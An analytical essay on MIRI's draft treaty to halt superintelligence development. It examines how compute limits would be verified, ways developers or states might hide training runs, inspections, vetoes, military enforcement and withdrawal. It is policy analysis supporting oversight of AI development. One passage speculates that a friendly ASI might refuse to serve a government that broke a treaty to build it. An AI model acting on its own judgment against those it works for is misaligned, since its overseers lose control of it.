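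States would also have to trust the mechanisms. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, could reveal users' locations or be shut down remotely, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts. Under the agreement, China would have to accept similar functions in almost all its AI chips, though it would share control of those functions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses one way the countries involved could build trust, by checking the hardware and code together.

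There is more disagreement about methods that work from outside the chip. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three measures, at least one of which would have to work for checks on inference to slow training substantially:

- tests that account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, by making them prove how much work they have done or how much memory is in use
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run cannot build on its earlier progress
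- recomputing outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden messages

Its author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who work alongside a data centre's staff, and can question them and examine the equipment, could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide.

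On-site inspectors could probably stop a company from openly using a whole data centre for training, but MIRI's limit is so low that the company would need only a small part of one. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the work in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, provided they could communicate fast enough. Slow cables therefore matter more than estimates of total use, because they can prevent the hidden chips from working together even when inspectors don't know what each chip is doing.

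In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and still needed more research and testing. If the agreement took effect soon, the CTB might have to order many chips switched off until its methods improved, though either superpower could veto the order.

### Training across many small clusters

A developer could try to avoid monitoring by spreading a training run over many sites, each with no more than sixteen H100s. At full speed, a hundred such sites could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week, though slow connections between them would make the run take longer. The draft makes this illegal by counting chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, but someone still has to discover that they are working together.

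Several other rules make the scheme harder. The memory limit restricts what each site can hold, the research ban covers better methods of decentralised training, and governments must make reasonable efforts to detect anyone accumulating chips. At 2025 prices, a hundred sites would need about $50 million worth of H100s, as well as staff, who might reveal the scheme. These obstacles would stop most private groups, but a government that had kept some chips off the register could overcome them much more easily. Methods published before the research ban would also remain available.

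Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every AI chip and every sale. They decided against it partly because they expect few chips to be left unregistered once states have registered their clusters. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate of smuggling into China, unless most of the smuggled chips are in large clusters that the Chinese government would find and declare. Registering individual chips would burden small companies and universities, but that seems justified to account for chips outside registered clusters.

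### When running a model advances research

Even if the verification body detected all training, people could still use inference on existing models to invent better algorithms. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI much in this way. That was plausible then, but it is less so now that leading companies rely on AI in their own research.

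The research ban would still forbid such work, but the methods for monitoring chips would mostly miss it. A model designing a new training algorithm is doing inference, as is one helping a student with homework, and slow cables would stop neither. Inspectors would have to examine what people ask models to do, which could expose private conversations and trade secrets. AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this screening is comprehensive. Requests for help with forbidden AI research could be harder to recognise, since they may look like ordinary programming.

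A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a training run just below the reporting threshold in under two minutes. If inspectors let a large data centre do such runs freely, AI researchers there could test hundreds of ideas a day without having to report any of the runs. The CTB would need to limit the total computation that a facility uses for small runs, or restrict most declared chips to inference.

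AI Frontiers proposes monitoring how AI companies use models internally, which is less intrusive than reading every customer's requests and covers the places where automated research is furthest along. This monitoring would not cover models that anyone can download. If each parameter takes up one byte, the 1,280 gigabytes allowed in an unmonitored cluster can hold a model with about a trillion parameters. The sixteen chips in such a cluster can do far less work than a large data centre, but a group could use them for forbidden research without ever running a model where an inspector could see it.

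Scher and colleagues accept that once models can substantially automate AI development, an agreement must control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. The draft leaves those measures to the CTB. A government negotiating the agreement now would have to decide at the outset which existing models people may still run and who may see how people use them.

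## Violations, withdrawal and the consent of the two powers

Chip monitoring works best on data centres that their owners have declared. Suppose a cooling technician in Indonesia finds 10,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, enough to complete a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Under the second draft, the technician's report could lead to an inspection within days, but only if the United States and China both agree.

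### From a tip to an accusation

The verification body would have no spies or satellites of its own. MIRI thinks giving an international agency intelligence services good enough to reassure governments would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments afraid of ASI will watch each other anyway. Member states would use their national technical means (satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing) and send their findings to the body's Information Consolidation division. They would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The IAEA already depends on its members for intelligence, and their satellite images and documents helped it investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

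Insiders are the other main source of information about violations. Satellites can't show what people are doing inside a military base, but an engineer who works there may be frightened enough by the project to report it. Both drafts would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives the body or a member state credible information about a violation. Governments could not prosecute or threaten these people or their families, employers could not dismiss them, and confidentiality agreements would not bind them. Other member states would offer them asylum. The IAEA's system has no such protections for informants, though the United States has often sheltered people with sensitive knowledge. A 1949 law let it admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers,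 but worry that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

The second draft's protections for sources conflict with its rule on sharing information. The CTB must keep a whistleblower's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer told the CTB about a secret Chinese data centre, the CTB would have to send the report to Beijing. Even if the report were anonymous, its details might identify the engineer. American intelligence agencies would have a similar problem, because the CTB would have to give the Chinese government any intercepted Chinese messages they shared. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the "third party rule", under which an agency needs the originator's permission to pass on shared intelligence, but the ban on filtering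 would not allow this.

The engineer and the agencies would both be better off avoiding the CTB and dealing directly with Washington, which the draft allows. The CTB would then learn least about the two countries most able to build ASI. The first draft has no such clause, so ISIA could have kept its sources secret from the state they accused.

Suppose the Indonesian technician goes to American officials. The United States notifies Indonesia and informs the Director-General and the Council. Indonesia must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and MIRI suspects that even five may be too many. The warehouse could complete four banned training runs in five days. But the United States would not have to wait for an answer, because any member may request a challenge inspection as soon as it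 has credible information.

### Inside the 24 hours

Once the Council calls for an inspection, Indonesia has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave. The chips would fill 1,250 standard servers, which would be hard to move unnoticed. But the operators could erase their records and send a finished model abroad over the internet. The inspectors would find the undeclared chips, which are themselves a violation, but might never learn what the chips had been used for.

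Both Indonesia and the United States must approve the inspectors. The CTB would keep lists of approved people, so states could settle most objections in advance, but the draft has no provision for a state that rejects every name. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. Twenty is enough for most countries, but the United States and China each have far more than 20 buildings that could hide a hundred chips.

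Meeting deadlines this short also depends on routine paperwork. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 28 years after the convention took effect, 51 of the organisation's 193 members had not told it where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for inspection teams.

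### Who can stop an inspection

The second draft requires consensus even when a Council member is the suspect, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or of a friendly country. Either could also stall, since the Council has no deadline for deciding. Under the first draft's majority rule, an accused superpower would have needed allies to stop an inspection.

MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Director-General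 picks the inspectors, and the accused state can refuse only an observer from the accuser's side. MIRI doesn't explain in either draft why it reversed the rule.

If the CTB adopted the convention's rule, neither superpower could block an inspection of itself. If the United States asked to inspect a site in China, neither country could vote, so nobody could stop the inspection. The United States and China would both have to object to stop an inspection that Japan requested in Indonesia. This would suit an agreement whose main purpose is to let two rivals check each other. Both would still worry about foreigners in their military bases, but the convention partly addresses this by letting a state protect sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation and propose alternatives to full access. The state must then make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish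 the facts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's record is a reason not to expect too much from a better rule. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. States have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines the clearest missed opportunity, which followed a chlorine attack that killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. A week after the attack, the United States, Britain and France fired more than a hundred missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, without asking for an inspection of any of them.

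OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three, the Barzah research centre, twice in 2017 and found nothing that broke the convention. Greengarden points out that the Syrian government had more than five weeks' warning before the first visit and that the inspectors did not see every area. This supports MIRI's 24-hour deadline. But the episode suggests that a government confident in its own intelligence may prefer a missile strike to an inspection that could find nothing.

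### Can the two powers check each other without consent?

The two powers would also check each other with their own intelligence services, whatever the CTB did. The veto therefore weakens verification less at large sites, which satellites can probably find. If China used its veto to keep inspectors out of a building that American satellites had photographed, the United States would have reason to suspect a violation.

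These conclusions might be wrong, though, because a government might refuse an inspection to hide a secret submarine programme rather than a secret AI project. Intelligence can often raise a suspicion that only a visit can settle, particularly for clusters of a few hundred chips. Most other members would be worse off, because they have no comparable intelligence services and would depend on what the two powers chose to tell them.

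Independent verification therefore replaces some of the evidence an inspection would provide, but it can't reassure a mistaken accuser. A modest fix would be to let the United States and China each inspect a fixed number of sites in the other's territory every year without a vote. The limit of 20 could serve as that quota.

### Sanctions and force

If the inspectors find the chips in Indonesia, the Council can order closer monitoring or new restrictions, make Indonesia give up the hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. Protective Actions are coercive steps to stop ASI development, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres. The consensus rule applies here too, so the Council could not find the United States or China in violation, for example for punishing a whistleblower, without that country's own vote.

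The CTB would have no forces, so states would carry out the Protective Actions. Any member could act without waiting for the Council's recommendation if it had credible evidence that a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, was working towards ASI or was about to start. Because of the draft's presumption about unauthorised training, the warehouse would be a legitimate target if it had exceeded the limits, even if its owners were not trying to build ASI.

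Under the draft, any use of force must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must also be a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must try to avoid harming civilians and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would end the attack. It must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

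The Council reviews each attack only after it has happened. In the first draft, a majority could condemn an attack as excessive, and the Council would report to the Conference of the Parties. In the second draft, the United States or China could bomb a data centre and then veto any finding against itself. The limits on attacks would bind weaker members much more tightly than the two countries most able to use force. Barring the attacker from voting in the review would be an obvious improvement.

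Most arms control agreements leave threats of this kind unspoken. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what will happen to a violator. An explicit article can also set limits. MIRI argues in its May 2026 *Summary* that states which understand the danger may attack ASI projects whether or not a treaty exists, and that the agreement gives them alternatives. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a similar argument, that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless and would therefore sabotage or strike American data centres.

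The article could permit a war or provoke one. A government could use weak evidence of an AI project as a pretext for an attack, and the other members would already have promised not to retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to armed attacks, and training an AI model isn't one. States outside the agreement would not have accepted MIRI's broader reading of self-defence or promised not to retaliate.

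MIRI's precedents show that governments do attack weapons programmes, but the results are less encouraging. The precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Eight months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. In Syria, American missiles hit an air base in 2017, and aircraft were taking off from it again within hours. After strikes on Syria in 2018, the Pentagon acknowledged that the country could probably still carry out chemical attacks.

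None of these targets had nuclear weapons. If the suspected data centre were in China or the United States, a strike could start a nuclear war, and a written promise not to retaliate would offer little reassurance. An ASI would be worse if MIRI is right about extinction, but the attacker would have to be very sure that the building contained a dangerous AI project. In the second draft, the veto and the article on force are more dangerous together than either would be alone, because the veto lets the suspect block the inspection that could confirm what the building contains.

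### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must move its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing ASI.

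Scher and colleagues concede that this may not work. After leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Security Council sanctions did not stop its programme. A country that left in order to build ASI would have even less reason to spend its last year in the treaty dismantling the hardware it needed. It could also move much faster than North Korea did, because its chips would already be running. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world had scrapped its AI chips and factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter warning.

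The exit terms can also punish the wrong country. Suppose the United States became convinced that China had a secret data centre, and China vetoed the inspection. To leave lawfully, the United States would have to disable its own AI chips or send them somewhere China approved, while the Chinese project carried on. An American president would almost certainly refuse, and would be more likely to break the agreement or attack.

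Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country shut them down permanently. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. The members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Any of these would provide a physical way to restrain a superpower that withdrew, which the current text lacks. But they would also give each government a way to cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated dispute.

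Governments will be tempted to leave the treaty if they think they could control an ASI. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, warns that the potential gains make any treaty on superintelligence unstable. He proposes a widely endorsed public norm that those who break such a treaty should lose more than they gain. A friendly ASI would know of this norm and might refuse to reward a government that had broken its word to build it. That prospect might worry a government that expected its ASI to be fair-minded, but not one that expected it simply to obey.

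### A path to adoption

MIRI's researchers do not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they present as one possible route and not as a recommendation:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and researching verification methods.
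2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most consequential AI systems every year, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work out how to build ASI safely, and governments prepare for its economic and political effects.
6. The world builds it.

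The stages have no dates. In its notes to the first draft, MIRI advised against taking smaller steps first, because it thought the situation was already out of control. The staged path seems more politically feasible, but every year spent on the early stages gives developers time to find more efficient algorithms and spread more chips around the world.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist, and judge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one. But MIRI argues in the *Summary* that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a near miss, a surge of public support or a change of mind among policymakers.

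By late 2026 the AI companies had moved somewhat closer to MIRI's position. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This effort resembles the verification research in the first stage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed letting the government block risky training runs and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But he opposes a general pause, and MIRI wants one that could last decades.

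President Trump has been much less receptive. In early November he accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). An agreement that put Chinese inspectors in American data centres would be an extremely robust form of regulation.

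China's government has been keener on international AI institutions, but mainly to spread the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would coordinate rules and help more countries benefit from AI. In 2024 the two powers agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, a narrow commitment that Scher and colleagues want to build on. There is no public sign that they are negotiating a halt, and no government appears to have taken up MIRI's draft.
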